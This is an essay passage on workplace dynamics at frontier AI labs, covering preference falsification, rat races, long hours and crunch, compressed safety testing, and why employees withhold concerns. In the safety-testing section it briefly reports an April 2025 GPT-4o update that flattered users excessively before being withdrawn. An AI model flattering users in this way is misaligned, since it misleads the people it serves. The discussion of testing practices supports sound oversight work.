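If preference falsification keeps employees quiet at a frontier AI lab, we would expect almost nobody to voice safety concerns in public for long periods, even as worries grow, and then many employees to speak out at once after a shock, such as an accident or a respected colleague's resignation. This could happen even if employees learn nothing new about the risk, because the shock may only have to convince them that others are about to speak.

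People with lower thresholds are likely to speak first. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than teachers with it. At a lab, the first to speak are likely to be former employees, people with savings, people a rival would readily hire, and those who object most strongly. People with unvested shares are likely to speak late. Most shocks will probably leave the norm in place, and two labs with nearly the same staff could respond very differently to the same event.

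This makes the theory hard to test, since both an outburst and continued silence would fit it. A mass disclosure could also happen because the news had changed people's minds. Only an anonymous survey from before the shock could show whether employees had changed their minds or had been hiding their views. If few employees had reported being worried, persuasion would be the better explanation. If half had reported it but only three had said so publicly, the rest were hiding their views.

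False enforcement implies that some of a dissenter's harshest critics will be colleagues who privately agree. Criticism is likely to be sharper when someone has just dissented and people feel that others are watching their reactions. The sharpest will probably come from those with the most reason to prove their loyalty, such as a new recruit from a rival lab or someone who signed a letter and later regretted it. Criticism is also likely to be harsher in closed teams than among people with friends across the company, and harsher on matters of judgment, such as whether two more weeks of testing would have been worthwhile, than on plain facts, such as whether a test took place.

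A lab could check this by copying Willer's design. It could ask employees to review a colleague who had objected to a launch, and randomly decide which reviews would carry the reviewer's name. If the signed reviews were harsher than the anonymous ones, some of the hostility would be put on for colleagues to see. If the anonymous ones were just as harsh, the dissenter's colleagues would really disagree with her, and she would gain little protection if they learned how many people privately shared her view.

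## Rat races: when everyone knows and no one can stop alone

Suppose the ten colleagues who work on Saturdays take an anonymous vote. All ten want to stop, nobody is surprised by the result, and nobody would think less of a colleague who stayed at home. They may still all come in next Saturday if the firm gives its only bonus to whoever works the most. A rat race like this can continue without anyone misjudging what the others want or punishing them for stopping.

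Ice hockey players once faced a similar problem. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why players chose not to wear helmets, even after one of them suffered a bad head injury from a stick. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favored a helmet rule when they voted in secret. A rule that applies to everyone puts no player at a disadvantage. *Newsweek* also mentioned vanity and fear of ridicule, so competition was only part of the explanation.

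### A race between two people

Suppose two engineers, Maya and Tom, compete for a yearly bonus worth 10 points to either of them. The firm gives it to whoever works longer and tosses a coin if they tie, so a tie is worth 5 points to each. Anyone who works long hours loses 3 points' worth of sleep and free evenings. In the table, Maya's result comes first in each pair.

| | Tom works moderate hours | Tom works long hours |
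|---|---|---|
| Maya works moderate hours | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Maya works long hours | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Tom works moderate hours, Maya gets 7 points by working long hours and 5 by working moderate hours. If Tom works long hours, she gets 2 by working long hours and 0 by working moderate hours. She therefore works long hours whatever she expects him to do, and so does he. Both end up with 2 points when they could have had 5, and neither is more likely to win the bonus. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

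Maya and Tom know that they would both prefer moderate hours, so they would learn nothing from a survey. A promise wouldn't help much either, since whoever broke it would gain 2 points. But if the firm fined anyone who worked long hours 3 points, Maya would get 4 points instead of 7 for outworking Tom, and -1 instead of 2 when both worked late. She would then do better by going home whatever Tom did, and the same would be true for him, so neither would pay the fine.

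They might keep the deal without a fine because the bonus is awarded every year. Maya could work moderate hours until the first year Tom breaks the deal, and long hours from then on. By breaking it, Tom would gain 2 points once and lose 3 in every later year. He would expect to lose overall if the chance of the contest continuing for another year is always above 40%. Two people who share an office could keep such a deal, but two hundred would find it much harder, especially if some worked at home at night where nobody could see.

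An employer can set up a race like this cheaply. *Labor, Leisure, and Law* (Kovvali and Masur, 2025) gives the example of a firm with two employees that promises a bonus to whoever works longer and says it will deduct the money from the other's pay. Both work longer and tie, so the firm gets the extra hours without paying a bonus.

*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) tested whether a prize keeps people at work longer. The researchers hired students for $25 to try out a tablet program in rooms of four. The students could leave with full pay after ten minutes, but were asked to stay as long as they could, up to forty. Without a prize, 7% stayed the full forty minutes. When the student with the highest output in each room won $30, 55% did, and the cost of each unit of output fell by over 30%. However, paying students for their individual output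 worked about as well, so they may have been responding to the money more than to the competition.

### Why law firms reward hours

Maya and Tom's firm rewards long hours for no obvious reason. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) suggests a reason that large American law firms reward them. These firms hire young lawyers on salary and later promote some to partner. Partners share the firm's profits. If fifty partners share equally, one who brings in an extra $100,000 keeps only $2,000, so each is tempted to ease off and live on the others' work. Partners therefore want to promote people who don't much mind working hard.

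A law firm's partners can't directly observe which associates mind long hours least, and any ambitious associate would claim not to mind them. But they can observe hours worked, which are more convincing because people who dislike long hours are less willing to work them. Suppose a partnership is worth 100 points to anyone. For each weekly hour above 40, a "long-hours" lawyer loses 3 points over her years as an associate, and a "short-hours" lawyer loses 5. If the firm demands 50 hours a week, a short-hours lawyer loses 50 points to gain 100, so he'll pretend to be keen. The firm has to demand more than 60 hours to deter him. At 61 hours, the long-hours lawyer loses 63 points, compared with 30 at 50 hours. She works the extra eleven hours a week only because he could otherwise imitate her.

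The idea comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1976 example was a production line that runs uncomfortably fast to keep out less hard-working people. Rebitzer and Taylor, in their later review *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, explain that one firm can't slow down alone because everyone the other firms had put off would apply to it. If all firms slowed down together, these people would spread out among them, and in the model every firm would be more profitable.

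To test the theory, Landers and her coauthors surveyed associates at two large East Coast firms. Most said they would prefer shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on how long the other associates worked. This is the best evidence for a rat race, in which an associate who cuts back looks uncommitted only if the others don't cut back too. If associates were simply tired, their colleagues' schedules would matter much less.

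The survey also suggests that associates may have misjudged what partners valued. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Rat Race* that partners ranked the quality of an associate's work as the most important factor in promotion, followed by willingness to work hard. About a third of the partners considered hours a very important sign of quality, but associates thought hours mattered most of all. If the partners were candid, associates worked some of those hours because of a misunderstanding that a frank conversation could have cleared up.

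Later polls confirm that associates would like to work less, but the polls don't show why associates work so much. In the ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, an unscientific online survey, 84.2% of 2,377 respondents said they would accept lower pay if their firm required them to bill clients for fewer hours. Overworked associates were probably the most likely to respond. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates in another survey would give up some salary for fewer billable hours, while partners seemed content. Partners have already been promoted, and in the model they are the people who minded the hours least to begin with.

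Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, explain the same hours without a rat race. In their model, new lawyers don't know whether they have the talent to be partners. The more tasks they do, the more everyone learns about their talent, so a heavy workload is a demanding but useful audition. As evidence, Barlevy and Neal show that lawyers with about ten years' experience work much less once they leave the partnership track, even though their hourly pay often rises. But people would also cut back after dropping out of a rat race. The associates' concern about one another's hours fits the rat race better, because an audition gives them less reason to care how much others work. A cap on hours would spare people wasted effort if they are in a rat race, but might leave a firm with fewer good partners if they are auditioning.

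### Consultants who faked it

Hours are a poor signal if people can fake them. *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (Reid, 2015) uses 115 interviews, performance evaluations and data on who left to study a consulting firm that expected complete devotion to work. Some consultants embraced the expectation. Others openly asked for lighter schedules and tended to get worse evaluations. A third group "passed" by quietly working less while appearing as devoted as anyone else.

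According to HRZone, 27% of the participants passed as ideal workers, and those who did so successfully got good ratings. Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* describes men who kept their weeks to 50 or 60 hours by taking local clients, which spared them most of the travel. The good ratings suggest that the firm rewarded the appearance of long hours, and that working fewer hours had not visibly harmed the work. But the men who passed might have been unusually efficient, so their colleagues couldn't necessarily have done the same.

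Passing also misleads everyone else about how much work a good rating takes. In Quartz's *How people succeed in high pressure jobs without working 80-hour weeks*, a consultant from the study says that most partners had no idea how light the hours were in one successful unit. A rat race can therefore create false beliefs about a workplace, even though it can continue without them.

### A required night off

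If consultants can't safely cut back alone, a team might do it together. In *Making Time Off Predictable*, Perlow and Porter (2009) tried this at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In their first trial, each of four consultants had to take a full day off every week, and BCG added a fifth person to make up the time. In the second, each member of another team had to stop work at six on one scheduled evening a week and not check email afterward, and BCG added nobody.

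The consultants resisted at first. One pointed out that in a promotion decision, someone with a day off every week would look worse than someone working long hours. Maya faces the same problem. The trials dealt with it by giving everyone the same kind of time off and making it compulsory. The teams met weekly to check who had taken theirs. Members of the second team took 98% of their scheduled nights off in the week planned.

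Ten more teams then tried the night off. Over five months, their average agreement with the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" rose from 3.7 to 5.2 out of 7. They also reported higher job satisfaction than other teams and thought they delivered more value to clients. Four years later, 88% of the consulting staff in BCG's Boston office were using the system, according to the chapter *Small Steps, Big Results* in Perlow's book about the project, *Sleeping with Your Smartphone*.

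People kept the practice after trying it, which is encouraging. But most of the reported benefits come from consultants rating their own teams, and the teams also got facilitators, weekly discussions and more attention from partners. Any of these could have raised morale without the night off. Perlow and Porter also don't report a fall in total hours. A consultant who takes Tuesday evening off can still work sixty hours a week, so the trials show only that a group can protect some time from a rat race.

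### What the extra hours produce

Output is easier to measure in a factory than in a consulting firm. In a study published in 2015, the economist John Pencavel analyzed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. He found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56.

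AI research differs from making shells, and nobody knows how many hours a researcher can work before her output levels off. Working until midnight may lead to a good idea or to an error that takes three days to find. A rat race can survive even if the last fourteen hours of the week produce nothing, because whoever decides on promotions still sees them as a sign of commitment. It can also survive if those hours produce a great deal, as long as the people working them would rather have had the time off.

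### The cap on residents' hours

In July 2003, the body that accredits American residency programs limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. Until then, some surgical residents had regularly worked more than 100. A resident who went home early would have left her patients to her colleagues and made her seniors doubt her, and a hospital that cut hours alone would have had to pay for extra staff. This was only partly a rat race, because hospitals set the schedules and residents can't easily change employers. Kovvali and Masur point out that an employer with such power can demand long hours even if workers aren't competing with each other.

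Christopher Landrigan and colleagues surveyed interns (first-year residents) before and after the change, and reported in 2006 that their average week had fallen from about 71 hours to 67. But more than 80% of interns had exceeded the limits in at least one month of the first year under the new rule. The rule reduced hours for people who couldn't have reduced them alone, though by less than intended.

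Researchers have found it much harder to show what limits do for patients. In 2014, the FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 surgical residency programs to standard or flexible rules. The flexible programs could ignore limits on shift length and rest between shifts, but still had to keep to 80 hours a week. In each group, about 9% of patients died or had a serious complication. A similar trial in 63 internal medicine programs, iCOMPARE, found that 12.5% of patients in flexible programs died within thirty days, against 12.2% in standard ones. After adjusting for death rates before the trial, the researchers judged the flexible rules no worse, within a margin they had set in advance. Interns under the flexible rules were less satisfied with their training and well-being than other interns, but their program directors were more satisfied than directors of standard programs.

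These trials suggest that longer shifts within the 80-hour cap cause little harm to the average patient. Both groups worked under the cap, so the trials could not show what the cap itself does, though some people cite them as evidence that limits on hours are useless.

Shorter shifts can backfire. In a 2020 trial in six pediatric intensive care units, residents made serious errors more often on schedules without very long shifts. They also had more patients each on those schedules, and the increase in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. BCG had avoided the problem in its first trial by adding a fifth consultant. If a lab capped hours without postponing its launch or hiring anyone, its staff could end up doing the same work in less time and doing it worse.

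### Disclosure or an enforceable limit

Publishing survey results may be enough to weaken a practice that rests on mistaken beliefs, but people in a rat race need a limit on hours, with a penalty that outweighs the benefit of working more, and someone who can check whether they keep to it. Checking is difficult because a limit changes which way people have reason to lie. Reid's consultants pretended to work more than they did, whereas a resident under a cap has a reason to report fewer hours than she worked.

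A survey can still help people get a limit adopted. The hockey players' secret ballots showed that a compulsory helmet rule would have the players' support, though the ballots alone didn't get anyone to wear one. An employer could also change what it rewards. If Maya and Tom's firm gave the bonus for the best work and ignored hours, they might both go home earlier, provided the firm could tell whose work was better.

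Competing firms can fall into the same trap as competing employees. Kovvali and Masur describe a service firm that wants to protect its staff by limiting when clients can reach them. Unless the whole market adopts the limit, the firm will lose business to rivals that promise to be always available. The numbers in the table could stay the same if we replaced Maya and Tom with two AI labs, and long hours with launching before testing is complete. Both labs would be better off if both tested properly, but each would launch early whatever it expected the other to do.

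A limit therefore has to cover everyone whose competition drives the practice. If one lab caps its employees' hours, they no longer have to outwork each other, but the lab may fall behind its rivals. It would then be under pressure to drop the cap or enforce it loosely. An agreement between labs would avoid this, but making one without the government might raise antitrust problems.

An informal deal works only if breaking it leads to losses later, even among a handful of labs, which can watch each other more easily than two hundred employees can. Tom keeps his word because he expects more bonuses in future years. A lab that believes the next model will settle who wins has no later round to worry about, so it may launch early even if its rivals are certain to retaliate.

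### The prediction for a lab

If a rat race sets the pace of work at a frontier AI lab, staff and leaders may openly agree that the pace is too fast and still keep it up. In that case, employees should already have a fairly accurate idea of what their colleagues think of the hours, unlike people in a state of pluralistic ignorance, so publishing those views should change little.

A lab could find out whether its employees are racing each other or rival labs by asking them three versions of the same question. Would you work a fifth less for a fifth less pay? Would you if everyone on your team did? Would you if every rival lab did too? If many people say yes only when their team joins in, they are mainly racing each other, and the lab could fix the problem itself. If most say yes only when the rivals join in, a rule inside one lab won't help much. People who say no every time may like the work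 or need the money.

Timing would also help test the rat-race explanation. If employees are racing each other, hours should rise before promotion decisions; if labs are racing each other, hours should rise after a rival's announcement. People should cut back once they have secured a promotion or all their shares have vested, whereas under effort justification, those who have worked the most should remain enthusiastic.

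Lab leaders who publicly call the pace dangerous while keeping to it are doing what this theory predicts. But a leader who says "we would slow down if the others did" could be describing a real trap or making an excuse for a pace they like. We can tell which by how they respond to a specific limit that would bind every lab and that outsiders could check. A trapped leader has good reason to support such a limit, but might still object if it were badly drafted.

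## Long hours and crunch at frontier AI labs

Any explanation for why frontier labs keep long hours depends on the hours being long. No lab seems to have published figures, so nearly all the evidence is testimony, much of it from unnamed people talking to journalists.

### What employees report

In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* story *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) did a lot to popularize the image of the 100-hour week. It describes a core group of researchers and executives at the biggest labs. According to PYMNTS, they normally worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and many compared the situation to being at war. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there didn't seem to be "any kind of natural stopping point."

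TechSpot's *AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) summarizes an investigation the BBC published in August 2026. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, reported working at least 70 hours most weeks and going in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken." Neither company answered the BBC's questions.

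These figures describe different things. Seventy hours was one person's ordinary week, 90 is what some people work during a push, and 100 is the top of the range for a small elite. Axios' *Overwork is so back* notes that the most extreme hours seem limited to a few very sought-after experts, some on seven-figure pay. Nobody has reported how many hours a typical employee works, so outsiders don't know whether recruiters or lawyers at the same companies work long hours too.

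A 100-hour week is close to the physical limit. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so working 100 of them leaves less than two hours a day for meals, travel and everything else. People can manage it for a while by sleeping less. Calvin French-Owen worked late on OpenAI's Codex while he had a newborn who woke him at 5:30, according to Gizmodo. But people also overestimate their hours. When John Robinson and colleagues compared Americans' estimates with time diaries in 2011, the estimates were about 5 to 10% too high, and the people who claimed the longest weeks exaggerated the most, so some of the reported 100-hour weeks may have been 80-hour weeks.

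### Start-ups and measured hours

Many of the most extreme stories about AI work come from start-ups. Some have adopted "996", a schedule from the Chinese tech industry that runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Axios reports that the start-up Sonatic advertised a job that required working on site seven days a week and came with free housing and a dating service subscription. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, quotes the founder of another start-up, Icon, who wanted only top engineers "with no life". Founders have reason to exaggerate, since such extreme demands may appeal to investors.

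The same newsletter gives a more modest figure from Google, whose co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in its AI unit that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". This shows how long he wanted them to work, but not how long they did. Start-ups aren't always harder places to work. The BBC's former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at one, except before releases.

The measured data are about people outside frontier AI labs. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, saw a jump in weekend takeout orders in San Francisco in 2025, which Axios takes as a sign that more people are working on Saturdays. That is probably true, but a takeout order doesn't show who ate the food or how long they stayed at work. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring employees, analyzed 9,140 knowledge workers and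 found that those who used AI had workdays up to 90 minutes longer. ActivTrak measured the time between the start and end of the workday, which can include a long lunch, and busy people may be quicker to take up AI. Still, a lab could collect this kind of record about its own staff in an afternoon.

### People who say they choose the hours

The researchers who spoke to the *Journal* said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice. Sewak said people have good ideas, know they are competing against time, and don't want to leave an idea unexplored.

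Nathan Lambert, who trains the openly available Olmo language models and does not work at a frontier lab, takes this enthusiasm seriously in Interconnects' *Burning out*. Lambert rowed for Cornell University and says that training twenty hours a week alongside a full-time degree can feel easy to someone who loves it. Lambert sees signs that many core members of OpenAI's team love their work in the same way, but also attributes the "choice" to the best researchers' feeling that they must keep going or fall behind. Maya, the engineer competing for a bonus, would also say, truthfully, that she chose her hours, but she would still be better off if she and Tom both went home.

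A former Meta employee told the BBC that the company moved people onto AI teams with little warning, and that anyone who refused had to quit. Workers called this being "drafted". TechSpot wrote that Meta has reportedly softened the practice, though many people had already been moved.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek may be an exception to the long hours. Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t do overtime*, quotes Liang telling staff that "We generally don't work overtime". He said that research needs a relaxed environment and that the company does very few things. Employees have no numerical targets, and Liang hopes that assigned work takes up no more than half their time. This is a founder's description of his own company. The staff he was addressing would have known if it was false, but employees cannot be relied on to correct their boss.

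OpenAI closed for a week in the summer of 2025 so that employees could recharge, although executives kept working, Verdict reports. Some staff had been working 80-hour weeks. Gizmodo dismissed the wellness explanation and called the closure a "strategic retreat" in a war for talent, because Meta was making enormous offers to OpenAI's researchers. It could easily have been both. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was also adjusting its pay then to retain staff.

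Like the Boston consultants' compulsory evenings off, a shared week off keeps people from falling behind their colleagues, who are also at home. But someone who works 80 hours in each of the other 51 weeks still averages more than 78 hours a week over the year. What employees told the BBC a year later suggests that the break didn't end crunch.

### Pay, mission and the freedom to leave

Money could explain much of this without any mistaken beliefs or attachment to suffering. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. Others think AI will eventually do much of their work, so their skills will command high pay for only a few more years. A person who believes that has a good reason to work extremely hard now. Even people who are already rich may still have this reason. A financial adviser who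 works with newly wealthy tech employees says they often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

Shares explain why people stay better than they explain why people work late. An employee whose shares vest over four years receives the same number whether she works 45 hours a week or 90, as long as she remains employed. The shares give her a reason to work 90 only if she could lose her job for working less. That may have been the case at OpenAI, where the former employee quoted by the BBC described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. If that is accurate, employees competing with colleagues to keep their jobs also risked losing their unvested shares.

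The mission is another motive, and it's hard to separate from the money. The Pragmatic Engineer says many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive soon and to mean "game over" for most competitors. If they're right, a few months of extra work might decide who controls the technology. Lambert doubts that the race has such a finish line and calls AI progress "a long-haul", but says the only reason to carry on is the hope of making AI good for the world. Lambert also says some colleagues are there for "generational wealth". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about such recruits.

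Top researchers can also leave, which counts against the idea that the labs trap them. Fortune (2026) describes a stream of well-known people leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry and went to Anthropic. But changing labs won't shorten their hours if every lab works the same way, so a researcher who wants both frontier work and a 45-hour week may have nowhere to go. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job has even fewer options.

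Some people do leave for their health, but the public cases are few and ambiguous. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026 and said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Axios notes that within days she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. She seems to have left more because of the burden of running a company than because of long hours. Amin Shali left Google in May 2026 and told the BBC that his sleep and health had improved. He had been working nights to fix internal systems, which he said failed more often because Google had moved computing resources to AI. So few public cases can't show whether labs lose more staff to exhaustion than other employers do.

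### Which explanations fit

No survey of what frontier lab employees privately think of their hours appears to be public. The closest surveys cover other groups. On the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, Spencer Greenberg described surveying people who work on causes such as existential risk and animal welfare. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Among those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had experienced burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological strain. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. A survey about psychological difficulties probably attracts people who have them, and people can have trouble switching off because they find their work fascinating.

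Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed tech workers in general for *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* and found that the share reporting significant burnout had risen from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year. More respondents worried about getting stuck in an unsustainable pace (46%) than about losing their job to AI (22%). The respondents were readers of a career newsletter, so they aren't a random sample of tech workers, let alone of lab employees. But the survey does suggest that some of the strain at labs is currently common across the tech industry.

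There is no direct evidence that lab employees misjudge what their colleagues think of the hours, as pluralistic ignorance would require. One hint comes from the neighboring community of people who work on these causes, where Greenberg says some compete to be the hardest worker "even past the point of it actually really being admired". Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, admitted that part of her wants her manager to think she works hard. Lambert says that plenty of the online talk about extreme schedules is showing off, which could give newcomers an inflated idea of how much everyone else works. But Sewak complained about the pace in a national newspaper under her own name, and if people at the labs are that open, their colleagues probably have a fair idea of how they feel.

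Effort justification predicts that the people who have endured the most crunch will defend it the most. French-Owen praised the pace after going through the Codex sprint, but Entrepreneur reports that 630,000 engineers were using the product in under two months, so he had reason to be proud whether or not he had suffered. The former employee who spoke to the BBC worked 70-hour weeks at the same company and came away critical. Both had left by the time they spoke, so neither is the loyal veteran the theory describes.

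Comparing veterans with newcomers would be difficult anyway. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year, which put French-Owen in "the top 30% by tenure", according to the software developer Simon Willison's post about French-Owen's recollections (Willison, 2025). Someone with eighteen months at the company was therefore already a veteran. Early recruits joined a much smaller organization and may have been keener from the start.

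Hazing is a poor explanation for the long hours, because senior people work them too, and at OpenAI executives were the ones who worked through the week off. There is also little sign of false enforcement. Published accounts of pressure mention managers, reviews and deadlines but rarely hostile colleagues, although reporters may not have asked about them.

The rat race is the remaining explanation and fits best. The former OpenAI employee described harsh reviews, and both Sewak and Lambert talk about falling behind. Lambert adds that labs can judge their own work only by comparing it with rivals' releases, a few times a year, which makes it hard to know when it would be safe to ease off. DeepSeek fits less well, since it faces the same rivals but reportedly keeps normal hours. Perhaps it can do so because it attempts less, as Liang says, in which case other labs could do the same. The evidence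 is also weaker than it looks, because someone who loves the work, or wants to get rich before the chance disappears, could give a journalist nearly the same quotes. Nobody seems to have asked employees whether they would cut back if everyone else did, which would distinguish these motives from the rat race.

### Crunch and safety testing

Outsiders have more reason to care about long hours if the people testing the models are tired or hurried. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team said that they had enough time to finish the tests, but that squeezing them into a week was not the best way to do it. A company spokesperson said OpenAI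 "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, had rated the persuasion risk as medium, and its policy permitted release at that level. These accounts are hard to reconcile from outside. But if the *Journal* is right about the hours, the team that had little time for testing was also working very long days.

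In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were getting less than a week for their safety checks. One person recalled having six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could have saved some of that time. However, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software, and that the model might be capable of more than METR's tests had shown.

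Deadlines have shortened testing at least twice, both times at OpenAI. It's less clear that crunch was the cause. A fixed launch date can produce both the short test period and the long days, and the long days may partly make up for the lost time. Suppose a tester needs fifteen eight-hour days, or 120 hours, and gets six days. She can still do 120 hours by working twenty hours a day, but she loses sleep, a colleague's second look, and the chance to notice on day ten that something was wrong on day three. If the lab kept the date and limited her to eight-hour days, she would finish only 48 hours of testing.

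More time for testing doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because other tests and trial users' reactions looked good. It called this the wrong decision. The failure had more to do with how OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns than with how long anyone worked.

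Labs' release schedules can also exhaust testers outside the labs. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relays a September 2026 *Financial Times* report on Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Several of its employees had reportedly taken leave or received counseling for their mental health. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense testing before new releases and the shock of watching AI improve and spread faster than expected. Shorter hours would help only with the strain of testing. The institute can't fix the problem just by managing its staff better, because it doesn't set the launch dates.

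These cases can't show how often testing gets cut short, because journalists hear about the launches that upset somebody. A lab whose staff never talk to reporters would look better than OpenAI no matter what it did. Nobody has published a comparison of the mistakes that tired and rested testers make on the same model.

### A survey that would fill the gaps

An outside organization could survey several labs at once and promise never to give employers individual answers or results for very small teams. Surveying about 400 randomly chosen people at each lab would estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question to within roughly five percentage points, if most of them replied. Getting enough replies would be difficult because people in the middle of a crunch are the least likely to fill in a survey. The organization could pay people for their time and contact the same people again after the launch.

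On randomly chosen days, over several months, it would ask participants what they had done the day before. It would also need to ask:

- what they think of the hours, the launch pace and the time allowed for testing, and what share of their own team they expect to agree
- whether they would give up a fifth of their pay to work a fifth less, alone or if others did the same
- when they joined, how many launches they have worked on, how many of their shares have yet to vest, and how easily they could find a similar job
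- what happened the last time they, or someone on their team, went home early during a push

The survey should also include new employees and people who have left.

Finding out whether labs use crunch in place of time that safety testers need would require records as well as opinions. For each release, a lab could give researchers the dates it finished and launched the model, the hours testers logged, the number of safety tests planned, and the number completed and checked by launch. It could also report how often testers asked for more time and how often they got it. None of this would reveal how the model works. If testers' hours rose as the interval between finishing and launching a model shrank, while the share of planned tests completed and checked fell, that would be good evidence that the lab was using crunch in place of time the testers needed.

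## Why employees defer and keep concerns to themselves

A tester who runs out of time can still tell the head of the launch that the results aren't ready, but many people in that position say nothing. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, followed by problems with how the organization worked. A man at a nonprofit said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

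The interviewees were part-time business students at one university who volunteered to talk about this subject, so 85% is probably too high for employees in general, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

### Fear, futility and rules of thumb

Of the people interviewed, 30% worried about getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% worried about damaging relationships they relied on, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Slightly fewer, 22.5%, mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. But a bad label can lead to much the same result without anyone deciding to punish the employee. Milliken and her coauthors suggest that colleagues stop trusting and helping a "troublemaker", whose work then gets worse.

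Whether an employee speaks up depends on both how much she fears the consequences and how likely she thinks objecting is to work. Suppose an engineer values a launch delay at 50 points, sees a 10% chance that her objection would bring one about, and expects to lose 8 points of goodwill by objecting. Her expected gain of 5 points is less than the 8 she would lose, so she says nothing. A believable promise of protection might reduce the loss to 4 points, or seeing that earlier objections had worked might raise her estimate of the chance to 20%. Either change would be enough to make her speak. An anonymous hotline that nobody answers reduces her fear but doesn't make her think objecting is more likely to work.

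Employees may stay silent more often because speaking up seems futile than because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes a 2009 American survey in which 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking seemed futile, against 20% who feared the consequences. At one multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear. The ranking depends on what counts as fear. If we add worries about labels and relationships to worries about punishment, fear is much more common than futility in the 2003 interviews. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher that their boss doesn't listen than to admit that they are scared.

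Some people never make the calculation because they are following a rule they have never questioned. James Detert and Amy Edmondson drew on interviews with more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company, as Edmondson describes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. In a 2011 paper they identified five "implicit voice theories", which are taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate:

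- A manager will take criticism of a process personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in public.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The employees withheld suggestions for improvement as well as bad news, although many managers would presumably have welcomed the suggestions. The rule that employees should have solid data before they speak up is a particular problem for safety, because early signs of danger are often too vague to prove anything.

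Kelman (2012), in *Innovation*, reports that Detert and Edmondson asked people about the things they feared and found that these had seldom happened to them. In another of their studies, whether people spoke up was strongly related to their assumed rules about doing so, and not at all to how they described their own boss's behavior. Kelman concludes that these employees were afraid of their own shadows. That goes too far, because someone who always keeps quiet will never have been punished for speaking, and several of the people Milliken and her coauthors interviewed had learned to be careful by watching what happened to others.

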